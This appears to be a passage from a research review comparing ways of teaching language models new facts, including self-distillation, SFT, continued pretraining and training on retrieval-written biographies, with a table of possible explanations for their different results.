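Self-distillation nearly matched perfect retrieval, and its largest advantage over SFT was on indirect questions, where a memorised answer helps least. Continued pretraining did badly, but it used only the original articles, so the result is weak evidence about EntiGraph. SFT did far better here than in the *PASTA* experiment, where SFT alone reached 26%. It isn't clear why, because the two experiments differ in language, articles, questions and grading.

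Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on the student's own answers. They tested this by having models learn from the same teacher's finished answers instead, which worked better than ordinary SFT but worse than the full method. The models in that experiment were learning to choose the right software tool for a request, not new facts. The evidence that the method limits forgetting also comes from teaching skills such as this one.

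The method needs a model that makes good use of text in its prompt. On science questions, it scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter model and 7 points higher with a 14-billion-parameter model. It also took about four times as long as SFT. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) had already applied self-distillation to new facts.

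### Why this may work when retrieval-written biographies failed

Lin and colleagues also had a copy of the model write biographies using retrieved documents, but training on those biographies lowered accuracy. Several differences could explain why the later methods did better, but researchers have tested only some of them.

| Possible reason | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| The test covers facts in the training documents | No direct comparison with subjects outside them |
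| The model sees each fact in many forms | Varied text beat the original documents in experiments by Ovadia and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues |
| The model stores the facts before learning to answer | Accuracy in *PASTA* fell sharply without continued pretraining |
| Training cancels differences in style | Reversing labels helped on QuALITY and AToKE |
| The model learns from corrections to its own answers | Tested on tool use, but not on new facts |
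| The training answers are more accurate | Not tested separately |

The most important difference is probably what the tests measure. A model that has learnt the details of 128 news articles should do well on questions about them, even if it has also picked up a habit of guessing.

Accuracy may matter too, since the biographies written with retrieval probably contained many errors. The teacher in the disaster experiment had an easier task because it answered narrow questions and was given the relevant information.

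Self-distillation can still teach a model to imitate style. Shenfeld and colleagues found that student models sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", even though they had no text to consult. Ignoring the first few tokens in training largely stopped this. The phrases are direct evidence that a model can pick up the habits of a writer with documents in view, which was one of the possible explanations for the *FLAME* result.

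To compare the methods fairly, researchers would need to train a model with each one on documents about the same people. They would then ask the models for biographies of those people and of people not in the documents, and count the correct claims, false claims and refusals. If self-distillation avoids the problem, it should add correct claims about the people in the documents without adding false claims about anyone else.
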